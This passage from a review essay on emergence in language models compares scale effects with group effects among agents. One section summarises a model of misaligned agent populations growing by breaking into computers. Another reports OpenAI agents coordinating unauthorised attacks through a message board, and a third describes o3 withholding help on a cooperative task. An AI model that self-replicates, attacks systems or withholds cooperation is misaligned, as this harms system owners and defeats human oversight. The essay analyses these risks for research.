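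*Physics of Agents* (2026) fitted a related set of equations to four models and found that all four were in the range that favours consensus, but the strength of the effect varied widely. The coefficient for influence between agents with a cooperative link was 2.10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.29 for Gemma-3n-E4B, a small model.

### Why large groups agree in the naming game

These results seem to contradict those from the naming game, where Flint and colleagues found that larger groups settle on the favoured word more reliably. Part of the conflict disappears because De Marzo and colleagues study whether a group agrees at all, while Flint and colleagues study which word wins when it does.

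Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, measured both outcomes in a version of the naming game without points. One agent labels an object, and a second agent adds the label to its memory. With GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the total number of interactions before agreement grew roughly with the square of the group size, so doubling the group roughly doubled the number of rounds each agent played. Larger groups were also more predictable. When eight GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

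Like Flint's team, Tanaka explains this by the smaller role of chance in large groups, and gives a formula for it. Each message is a random draw from the speaker's preferences, and the listener moves a fraction α of the way towards the label it receives. If speakers have a slight bias *h* towards one label, that label wins with a probability of about

1/(1 + e^(−*Nh*/α))

If α is 0.2 and *h* is 0.005, the favoured label wins 55% of the time with 8 agents, 92% with 100 and practically always with 800. The formula assumes a fixed bias, so it can't produce the reversals that Flint's team found.

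The two designs still give different results. GPT-4o agents agree in the naming game in groups of 800, ten times the critical size that De Marzo and colleagues measured for the same model in the other design. This is probably because of what each agent sees. In the naming game, an agent sees one partner's choice at a time, whatever the group's size, so agreement among 1,000 agents is as stable as agreement among ten. In the other design, an agent has no memory and makes each new choice from a list that grows with the group, so each additional agent adds another chance of dissent. Running one model in both designs with the same memory would test this explanation.

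The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes larger communities as hindering consensus unless the models' language abilities are high. This fairly summarizes the experiments with a full list of opinions, but it doesn't hold for groups in general. One-to-one encounters don't guarantee agreement either, since some of Flint's large Llama groups never reached it.

### Whether stronger models make better teams

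Agreeing on an arbitrary letter is a narrow skill. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested teams on practical work. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: isolated agents whose outputs a program joins, agents that discuss the task, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. Every arrangement had the same total computation budget. The table shows average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

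| Task | One agent | Team that discusses | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

The type of task matters most. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, and a coordinator combines what they find. But crafting an item in Minecraft may take only three steps, each dependent on the one before. A team splits this into separate jobs, such as looking up the recipe and checking the inventory, and uses its tokens on messages about them.

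More capable models did better in every arrangement. Success rose linearly with an index of general capability, with no sign of a faster rise among the most capable models. Within this range, then, teamwork improves gradually with capability rather than appearing suddenly in strong models.

Stronger models may gain less from working in a team. According to Kim, Gu and colleagues, adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A plausible reason is that a team can only improve on tasks that one agent would fail, but its agents have to coordinate on all of them. The rule fits the software results, and in a later check it held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It does not fit the office tasks, where discussion helped slightly even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. The link between single-agent success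 and the effect of adding agents was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. That analysis still supported the less surprising finding that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better.

They also varied the model and the number of agents separately, using teams of one, three, five, seven and nine. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro that used discussion did best with fewer. The pattern for agreement was the opposite, with stronger models able to support larger groups, but the two results don't conflict because reaching agreement and completing a task are different outcomes. Two models are too few to establish a trend. The computation budget was also fixed, so each agent in a larger team had less to work with, and some of the decline in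 larger teams could occur even if the messages did no harm.

Mixing strong and weak models gave uneven results on the web research benchmark. A weaker Claude model coordinating stronger ones scored 42%, against 32% for a team of only the stronger model. But across a wider set of 13 mixed teams, those with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below comparable teams of strong models, and those that discussed the task scored only two points higher.

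### When agents have competing interests

A capable agent may also serve its own user at the expense of the group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to describe a strategy for a game, with either a selfish or a collective attitude, and then to write it as a program. The programs played one another in groups of 4 to 256. Using fixed programs made large groups practical, but it meant that no language model responded to events during a game.

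When each group contained only one model's strategies, performance differed substantially among the three models. Gemini's selfish and collective strategies were the most alike, which suggests that the user's instruction made the least difference for Gemini. These results are evidence that the choice of model matters. They are not evidence that stronger models cooperate better, because the researchers did not compare weaker and stronger versions of one model.

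In another test, 512 simulated users copied the model and attitude of more successful users. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low. In one of the games, each player can keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which the game doubles and divides equally. Everyone receives two units if all players contribute and keeps one if nobody does. But a player in a group of *N* gets back only 2/*N* of its own contribution, which is half a unit in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64. A larger group therefore makes selfishness more profitable in this game whatever model wrote the strategies, so the effect of group size is partly due to the incentives.

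Agreement also doesn't mean that a group is right. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied populations of eight models. With four of them, including the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, discussion led agents to agree confidently on false claims, however the researchers connected them. The paper reports that this "does not go away with model size". In other experiments, the effect of stubborn agents depended on the model. When 10% of the agents refused to change their position, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 91% to 70% for Qwen's seven-billion-parameter model and from 100% to zero for Llama. Unlike the committed minorities in the naming game, the stubborn agents rarely won the others over and mostly just prevented agreement.

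### A population threshold in theory

Capability and population size combine in a more alarming way in *Ecology of AI Agents*. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) use a mathematical model to study when a population of misaligned agents could sustain itself by breaking into computers and using them to run more agents. The paper contains no experiment on such a population. Their concern follows an incident in which OpenAI's agents set up a message board to share security weaknesses and coordinate unauthorised attacks on other companies' systems.

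Suppose first that agents work alone. During each period, an agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds with probability *q*, each success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members. If τ is the length of a period, the number of agents *N* changes according to

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

The population grows if *q* is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if *q* is smaller. Its size doesn't affect which happens, because doubling the population doubles both gains and losses.

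Now suppose that the agents work together on one attempt, which succeeds with a probability *p*(*N*) that rises with the size of the group. The equation becomes

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ]

A small population may then shrink while a large one, made of identical agents, grows. Ecologists know this pattern from species that depend on cooperation and call it a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka's formula for the probability of success is

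*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*g*)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate testers measured with *N*₀ agents, and *g* describes how much collaboration helps. In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, but the population needs 20% to grow. If *g* is 0.035, the population starts to grow at about 463 agents, so a test with 16 would give false reassurance.

In the formula, the threshold also depends strongly on the model. If the 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would fall from 463 to about 90. Doubling *g* would lower it to about 86. Small errors in measuring the success rate or *g* would therefore make an estimate of the threshold almost useless.

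The result depends on several assumptions:

- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- A successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the existing population, and computers to run them on do not become scarce.
- Each agent is equally likely to be lost whatever the population size, so a large population is no easier to detect.
- Useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents, without a bottleneck in communication.
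- Each further step of search costs exponentially more and resolves the same share of the remaining failures.
- Gains exceed losses if every attempt succeeds (κ is greater than μ).

Larger populations would probably attract more attention and run short of computers, and either could remove the threshold or stop growth soon after it. The assumption about useful work also looks optimistic given the coordination overhead that Kim, Gu and colleagues measured, although their teams shared a fixed computation budget, whereas here each new agent brings its own computation. However, Crawley and Tanaka cite a study in which success at reproducing software kept rising with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024 of them. OpenAI's published cybersecurity data go up to only 16 agents, although it ran about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem. Crawley and Tanaka say their model does not establish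 whether any current population is near a threshold. They recommend increasing populations gradually in controlled environments and measuring how success changes.

### A debate inside one model

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and it often reads like a group discussion, with questions, objections ("Wait, that can't be right") and changes of approach. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared what two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote on 8,262 problems with what four ordinary chat models wrote. Another language model counted the conversational behaviours in each text and estimated how many voices it contained. In the text for one chemistry problem, it identified five voices, including a sceptical checker.

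These behaviours were rare in the chat models at every size from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 showed far more of them than DeepSeek-V3, although both have 671 billion parameters and come from the same base model. The main difference is that DeepSeek trained R1 to reason, using reinforcement learning. Kim, Lai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter base model, rewarding it for correct answers and the right format. Questions and conflicting views became more frequent, and after 120 training steps the text seemed to contain two voices that referred to themselves as "we".

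The simulated debate therefore isn't a case of emergence with scale. It is rare in a chat model with 671 billion parameters but appears in a model less than a hundredth of that size after a different kind of training. Reinforcement learning adds some training computation, which is one measure of scale, but training the small model still took far less computation in total than training the large one.

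It isn't emergence from interaction either, because there is only one agent. A single model with one set of parameters writes every voice, and each voice has access to everything the others have written. Each voice responds to earlier text, but every sentence a language model writes depends on earlier text. If that counted as interaction between agents, any long answer would be a multi-agent system.

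However, running two agents can be equivalent to running one model. If both agents use the same model and instructions, and each reads the complete transcript before adding to it, a single model continuing that transcript would produce the same text with the same probabilities. Under this definition, agents are separate when they differ in what they receive or how they respond, for example because they have private memories, different prompts or different parameters. The copies in the naming game qualify because each has its own record of encounters. An experimenter could turn the simulated debate into a real one by giving each voice its own context and passing on only selected messages, and could then measure whether the separation changed the answers.

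Bommasani and colleagues define emergence more broadly, as behaviour that training induces without anyone constructing it. The debate fits that definition because the researchers rewarded correct answers, not conversation. It might also be emergent among the model's own parts, but only if someone found internal variables that corresponded to the voices and predicted what the model writes next.

Kim, Lai and colleagues found a feature inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that is linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the text became more conversational. This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but it doesn't show that the network contains several voices. The model also checked its results much more often, which could explain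 much of the gain, and a person working alone can do that too.

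## What goes wrong when the two are treated as one

Emergence with scale and emergence from interaction require different experiments, and where a developer has to intervene to prevent an effect depends on which kind it is.

| | Emergence with scale | Emergence from interaction |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers compare | Smaller and larger models | A group and its members alone |
| What varies | Parameters, training data, training computation | Whether and how agents influence one another |
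| What stays fixed | Design, kind of data, training method, metric | Model, instructions, total computation, rule for combining answers |
| When the effect arises | During training | While the agents run |
| Evidence for it | Small models score at chance, larger ones well above | The group does something that isolated agents do not |
| Evidence against it | Small models prove to have the ability after all | Isolated agents, or agents with messages cut, do the same |
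| Where to intervene | Training data, training method, release of the model | Messages, memory, number of agents, who meets whom |

Either kind of emergence can occur without the other. GPT-3 learned three-digit addition without interacting with another model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group effect that involves no language model. It occurs with Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from trial and error which actions bring reward. Under modest conditions, a program that learns this way on its own settles on the best strategy. When several programs use the same method at once and their interests partly conflict, their strategies can cycle without ever settling.

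### Stronger models and cooperation

Larger models gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, but a stronger model makes a better-coordinated group only if whatever raises its own scores also makes it better at working with others. In De Marzo's experiments, stronger models could bring larger groups to full agreement, but in games that reward selfishness, stronger models are often no better at working together.

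Greater model capability can help or hurt a group, depending on the game. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that groups with more reasoning models cooperated less in cooperation games and earned less over repeated rounds. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports the same tendency in games where players can benefit from a shared pool without paying into it. But it also describes an earlier study in which agents shared a limited resource and the smaller models often overused it.

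In games like these, an agent gains something by refusing to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined a task in which agents had a cooperative goal and lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 still wrote about the task as a negotiation, using terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. GPT-4.1-mini showed almost no sign of deliberately withholding help, but it performed poorly because it was not competent enough. The paper acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of causing it, so the word counts are only suggestive. If they do reflect why o3 failed to cooperate, the two models failed for different reasons, and greater capability would fix only GPT-4.1-mini's failure.

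A reasoning model can also coordinate badly without being selfish. In further tests of Riedl's number-guessing game, Qwen3 tended to get stuck in loops. For example, an agent might guess 15 and be told that the group's total is too low, then guess 16 and be told that it is too high. No whole number lies between the two, and the feedback makes sense only if the agent remembers that the others are changing their guesses too. Qwen3 didn't account for this and kept repeating the same reasoning. Riedl's remedy was to instruct agents to repeat their last guess after re-evaluating it more than once.

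### Extra agents and extra parameters

Adding parameters gave models new abilities, but that does not mean adding agents will do the same. Training adjusts all the parameters of a larger model together, so the extra ones can be used for work that a smaller model had no room for. An extra agent is usually another copy of the same trained model. Such a copy adds another attempt, more space for text and perhaps a different prompt, but no knowledge that the first copy lacked.

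*Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian et al., 2024) tested whether adding agents works like adding neurons. Its system, MacNet, arranges copies of GPT-3.5 in a network without loops. An "actor" at each node produces a piece of work, such as an answer or a program, and a "critic" on each link tells the next actor how to improve it. The agents pass on only the revised work, not the conversation behind it, which keeps the prompts from growing too long.

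The team varied the number of nodes from 1 to 64, doubling it each time, and tried chains, trees and denser networks. Each link also has an agent, so the number of agents depends on the network's shape. A chain of 64 nodes has 63 links and 127 agents, while a mesh that links every pair of 64 nodes has 2,016 links and 2,080 agents. The team tested the networks on general knowledge, short programs, whole software projects and creative writing, and averaged the four scores into one measure of quality.

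Quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Qian and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to it:

*f*(*V*) = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log *V* − α))) + δ

Here *V* is the number of nodes, δ is the level from which the curve rises, γ is the size of the rise, α sets its midpoint, and β sets its steepness. They call the rise "collaborative emergence" and write that it comes earlier than "neural emergence". Most of their networks levelled off at about a hundred agents, whereas a model needs at least a billion parameters and 10²² FLOPs of training before emergent abilities appear.

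The experiment also tested simpler methods, such as majority voting, with the same number of model calls as the networks, a comparison that many studies of teams lack. Voting improved performance by only 0.9% and stopped helping at about eight agents, so extra attempts and a vote don't explain the networks' gains.

Other explanations remain. In the main comparison, with about four nodes, the six network shapes averaged 0.61 for quality, against 0.58 for a single agent that reasoned step by step. Removing the agents' individual profiles lowered performance by 3.67%, more than half of that advantage. Agents working in isolation could have had profiles too. The work also became about 7.5 times as long between 1 and 16 nodes, and the team notes that longer work scores higher on some of the metrics. A fairer comparison would use a single agent that had the same profiles and revised its own work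 equally often.

The shape of the curve is weak evidence of a sudden change. The team fitted four parameters to seven network sizes for each network shape, and the formula uses a logarithmic scale, on which going from 1 node to 2 counts as much as going from 32 to 64. With natural logarithms, the formula equals γ*V*^β / (*V*^β + e^(αβ)) + δ. If β is greater than 1, the curve is also S-shaped on an ordinary scale. If β is 1 or less, each extra node adds less than the one before it from the start, and the slow beginning comes only from the logarithmic scale.

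### Whether agents and neurons share a timeline

Saying that emergence comes "earlier" with agents than with model scale compares the end of one curve with the start of another. Most of the agent networks stop improving at a hundred agents, while abilities start to appear in single models at 10²² FLOPs. A hundred agents also can't be compared directly with a billion parameters, because each agent is a full copy of GPT-3.5 and a parameter is only one small part of a model.

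Computation would provide a common unit. Running a model takes roughly two FLOPs per parameter for each token, so a hundred agents that each write 1,000 tokens with a model the size of GPT-3 need about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, far less than 10²². But the model must be trained before the agents can run, and training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. Once training is included, collaboration comes after the abilities that scale produced, and depends on them.

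Qian and colleagues partly recognise this when they explain the difference by noting that neurons must be trained from scratch, whereas agents start with the model's knowledge. This is a good reason to think that coordination can get more out of an existing model with few extra resources, which is the practical point of their paper. It is also a reason not to put the two on one timeline.

Their explanation for the rise in quality is closer to aggregation than the name "collaborative emergence" suggests. They found that critics in larger networks raised many more kinds of issue, including rare ones. Suppose each critic has a 0.1% chance of noticing a certain fault. At least one critic would notice it 0.6% of the time in a mesh of 4 nodes (6 critics), 11% of the time with 16 nodes (120 critics), and 87% of the time with 64 nodes (2,016 critics). But 2,016 isolated critics would notice it just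 as often. Interaction matters at the next step, when an actor acts on a critic's suggestion, which happened 93% of the time. Giving one actor all the suggestions from isolated critics would show whether the network adds anything further.

### Safe alone and safe in numbers

A developer who has tested a model thoroughly might conclude that a large group of copies will be safe too. This assumes that an agent behaves the same way with its peers, even after many exchanges, as it does in a test without them.

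*The Memory Curse* (2026) provides a counterexample. Its agents played several games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both lose out if both do it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answering without reasoning first, cooperated 99% of the time when the history of play was one round long and 25% of the time when it was 80 rounds long. The model's parameters and the game were the same, and a test with a short history would have missed the change. Three other models, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, cooperated almost always at every length. The effect therefore varies by model but doesn't track size, since Gemma is smaller than GPT-OSS-20B and Llama is much larger.

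The naming-game groups are another counterexample, because they formed a bias that no single agent had. Good behaviour by every agent may not be enough either. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents faithfully serving different people can still conflict if those people's interests diverge. Testing whether each agent obeys its own user would not reveal this.

Tests on a single agent can be informative about a group if they include the situations that a group would create, as Baumann and Starnini's predictions of how posts spread show. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates the two too sharply when it describes collusion, cascading failures and leaks of information between agents as dynamics that "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". That is true of ordinary evaluations, which show an agent no peers.

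### Doubts about jumps

Someone persuaded by Schaeffer's argument that strict metrics can make gradual progress look sudden would be wrong to dismiss most emergent group behaviour for the same reason, because the evidence for it usually isn't a curve of scores against model size. The collective bias in the naming game, for example, appeared in groups built from a single model, so a smoother metric for comparing models could not remove it. Group effects are also older than language models. Hammond and colleagues cite a swarm of simple robots, inspired by termites, that builds large structures without central coordination.

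The objection does apply when a claim about a group rests on an all-or-nothing score. De Marzo's critical group size, for example, is a limit on unanimous agreement. Suppose each agent in a settled group dissents 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 99% of the agents agree whatever the group's size, but a group of 10 is unanimous about 90% of the time and a group of 1,000 almost never is. The loss of unanimity is therefore an effect of the metric, but the lasting majority is not, because isolated agents without a bias would split about evenly.

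### A team's success and the Navier–Stokes proof

A team of agents makes more attempts and uses more computation than a single agent, so it may be a mistake to credit the exchange between its members when the team solves a problem that single agents could not. In Choi's experiments, five isolated agents with a vote did better on average than five that debated.

The question matters most for the largest results. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output,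 or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. The agents therefore did most of their writing between messages, though a few messages could still have been decisive.

Several other things could have contributed:

- **The model.** The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the effort.
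- **An earlier result.** OpenAI gave the agents a solution to a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents had found it in about 50 hours.
- **Pooled insights.** OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from separate groups of agents and then prompted the groups with them.
- **People.** OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to this one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

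To separate the model's contribution from that of coordination, an experimenter would test a weaker and a stronger model, each with isolated agents and then with communicating agents. All four setups would need the same tools, earlier results, human help and number of tokens. The experimenter would also test each setup on several problems, since one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate. The table shows invented results for such an experiment.

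| | Isolated agents | Communicating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0% solved | 10% solved |
| Stronger model | 20% solved | 70% solved |

In this example, communication adds 10 points with the weaker model and 50 with the stronger one. If the effects of the stronger model and communication were independent, together they would add 30 points (20 + 10). They add 70, and the extra 40 appear only when the two are combined, so no single figure measures how much of the success was due to coordination.

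The real figures might be quite different. A computer can check a formal proof, so isolated agents don't need to vote on an answer, and one correct proof among thousands of failures is enough. If each isolated agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof, about ten out of 10,000 would find one. Coordination would then have been unnecessary, even though the coordinating agents sent millions of messages.

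Comparing the group with one agent is harder, because running many agents saved time whether or not their messages helped. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, a single agent at the same speed would need about 100 years to do as much.

OpenAI's account includes no run with isolated agents. Cost is one obstacle, since Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The experiment would be cheaper at the scale of the Euler problem, because 100 agents working for 50 hours is less than a hundredth of the effort. Researchers would have to use problems whose solutions were not yet public, or keep the solutions from the agents.

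### Emergent risks and the tests for them

Both meanings of emergence have reached AI policy, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how the scale meaning did. Ganguli and colleagues argued that unpredictable capabilities make models hard to govern, especially if those capabilities include deception. European law now classifies models as posing systemic risk based on whether they have "high impact capabilities", and leaves technical experts to work out what those are.

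Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviours as those that a system of interacting parts exhibits but none of its parts exhibits when viewed individually. They exclude "mere accumulations", and they explain in a footnote that their meaning concerns the number of agents, while that of Wei and colleagues concerns the number of parameters. They are particularly concerned with emergent agency, in which a group acquires dangerous capabilities or goals of its own. One termite cannot build a mound, for example, but a colony can, and an observer can predict much of what the colony does by treating the mound as its goal. In a hypothetical case, moderation bots on a social network each filter content or increase engagement, but together they shift users' political views.

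In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among language-model agents. OpenAI's agents have since set up a message board to share security weaknesses, as Crawley and Tanaka describe. This was coordination, but agents that already shared a goal could coordinate this way without the group having a goal of its own.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, treats the two kinds of risk in different chapters. In one, it warns that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. In another, it describes how errors can spread from agent to agent, for instance when a lead agent divides a literature review among several others, but notes that evidence of such failures in deployed systems is limited. The report's evidence dates from before December 2025, so it predates Moltbook and the Navier–Stokes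 proof.

The same passage on multi-agent systems also covers correlated failures, in which agents built on one model fail in the same way. These failures can happen without interaction, because isolated copies with the same flaw will also fail together. "Multi-agent risk" is therefore a broader category than emergence from interaction, and each risk in it needs its own test.

| Risk | Kind of emergence | Test that could find it |
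|---|---|---|
| A larger model can carry out an attack that smaller ones could not | With scale | Measure success at each step of the task in models of increasing size |
| Many copies share a flaw and fail together | Neither | Give isolated copies the same input |
| One agent's error spreads and grows | From interaction | Plant an error in one agent, then repeat with messages cut |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high together | From interaction | Run the market with and without sight of rivals' prices |
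| A group pursues a goal that no member has | From interaction | Run closed groups for a long time, with isolated agents for comparison |

Tests for new abilities in a single model are further advanced. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when induction heads, components that continue patterns from earlier in the text, will form in a particular training run. The forecasts use a warning sign inside the network and include a margin of error. The study also measures false alarms, using runs where the ability never appears. Predicting when a known component will form is much easier than predicting an unknown ability in a larger model, but the method sets a useful standard for what counts as a forecast. The method could not detect a convention or a price cartel, because these form after training.

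Tests on groups are expensive because they require many copies of a model, and Hammond and colleagues add that realistic test environments are hard to build. They still call for group evaluations because developers mostly test AI systems in isolation. Experts also appear to regard groups as a separate problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, gives multi-agent risks their own category.

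Confusing the two can lead to rules that control the wrong quantity. Some regulations impose extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can now improve performance by using more computation when a model runs, which may make such thresholds less effective. The thresholds don't account for the number of agents at all, because training takes the same computation whether the developer then runs one copy or 10,000.

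Developers can limit interaction between agents without retraining any models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's framework for managed agents caps how many can run at once, limits how far they can delegate tasks and keeps some of their contexts separate. Hammond and colleagues suggest forced pauses, like the halt in trading during the 2010 flash crash. They also propose staggering updates so that many agents don't change their behaviour at once. None of these measures would remove a dangerous ability that a single copy of a model already has.

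### The case for a shared concept

Both meanings come from Anderson's essay, in which a system's growth and the interaction among its parts together produce new behaviour, and Hopfield's memory network fits both definitions. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, give a more practical reason to study the two together. In earlier research on multi-agent learning, agents usually started with no knowledge and learned to deal with one another by trial and error, whereas agents based on language models already have extensive social knowledge from training when they meet.

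Ferrarotti's team compares this to a long debate in psychology over whether character or situation explains what people do. Psychologists widely accept that both matter. For agents, training supplies something like a character, and the exchange with other agents is part of the situation. It makes sense to study the model and communication together because, in the invented results for the Navier–Stokes experiment, 40 points come from combining them, and a study of either alone would miss those points.

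Training and interaction can also happen at the same time. Ferrarotti and colleagues cite work in which models became better at reasoning by playing competitive games against themselves. When such games are part of training, interaction changes the parameters, and the distinction between the effects of training and of running the model no longer holds. In most current systems, however, agents influence one another only through the text in their prompts, so a behaviour that formed in one group may disappear when an agent leaves it.

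All this is reason to study the two causes together, but not to use one word for both without explanation. Ferrarotti's team itself uses the term "second-order emergence" for the behaviour of a collective. It also proposes benchmarks that would separate the effects of training, including model scale, from those of prompts and past interactions, which researchers must do before they can measure how the two causes combine.

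### What to specify

An author who calls an ability emergent with scale should name the models, say how their training differed, and give the metric and the number of test questions and training runs for each data point. It also helps to say whether "emergent" means that the ability is new, appeared suddenly or was not predicted, since each claim needs different evidence.

For a claim about a group of agents, the author should state which model was used, how many agents there were, what each one could see and remember, and what earned a reward. The author should also report a result for isolated agents given the same computation and the same rule for combining their outputs. If people chose the problem, passed on results or edited messages, the author should say so.

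A precise claim may not need the word "emergence". Readers can check the following claim however they define the term: "Groups of 24 Llama 3.1 agents, each remembering its last five encounters, settled on M in all 40 runs, while agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time."
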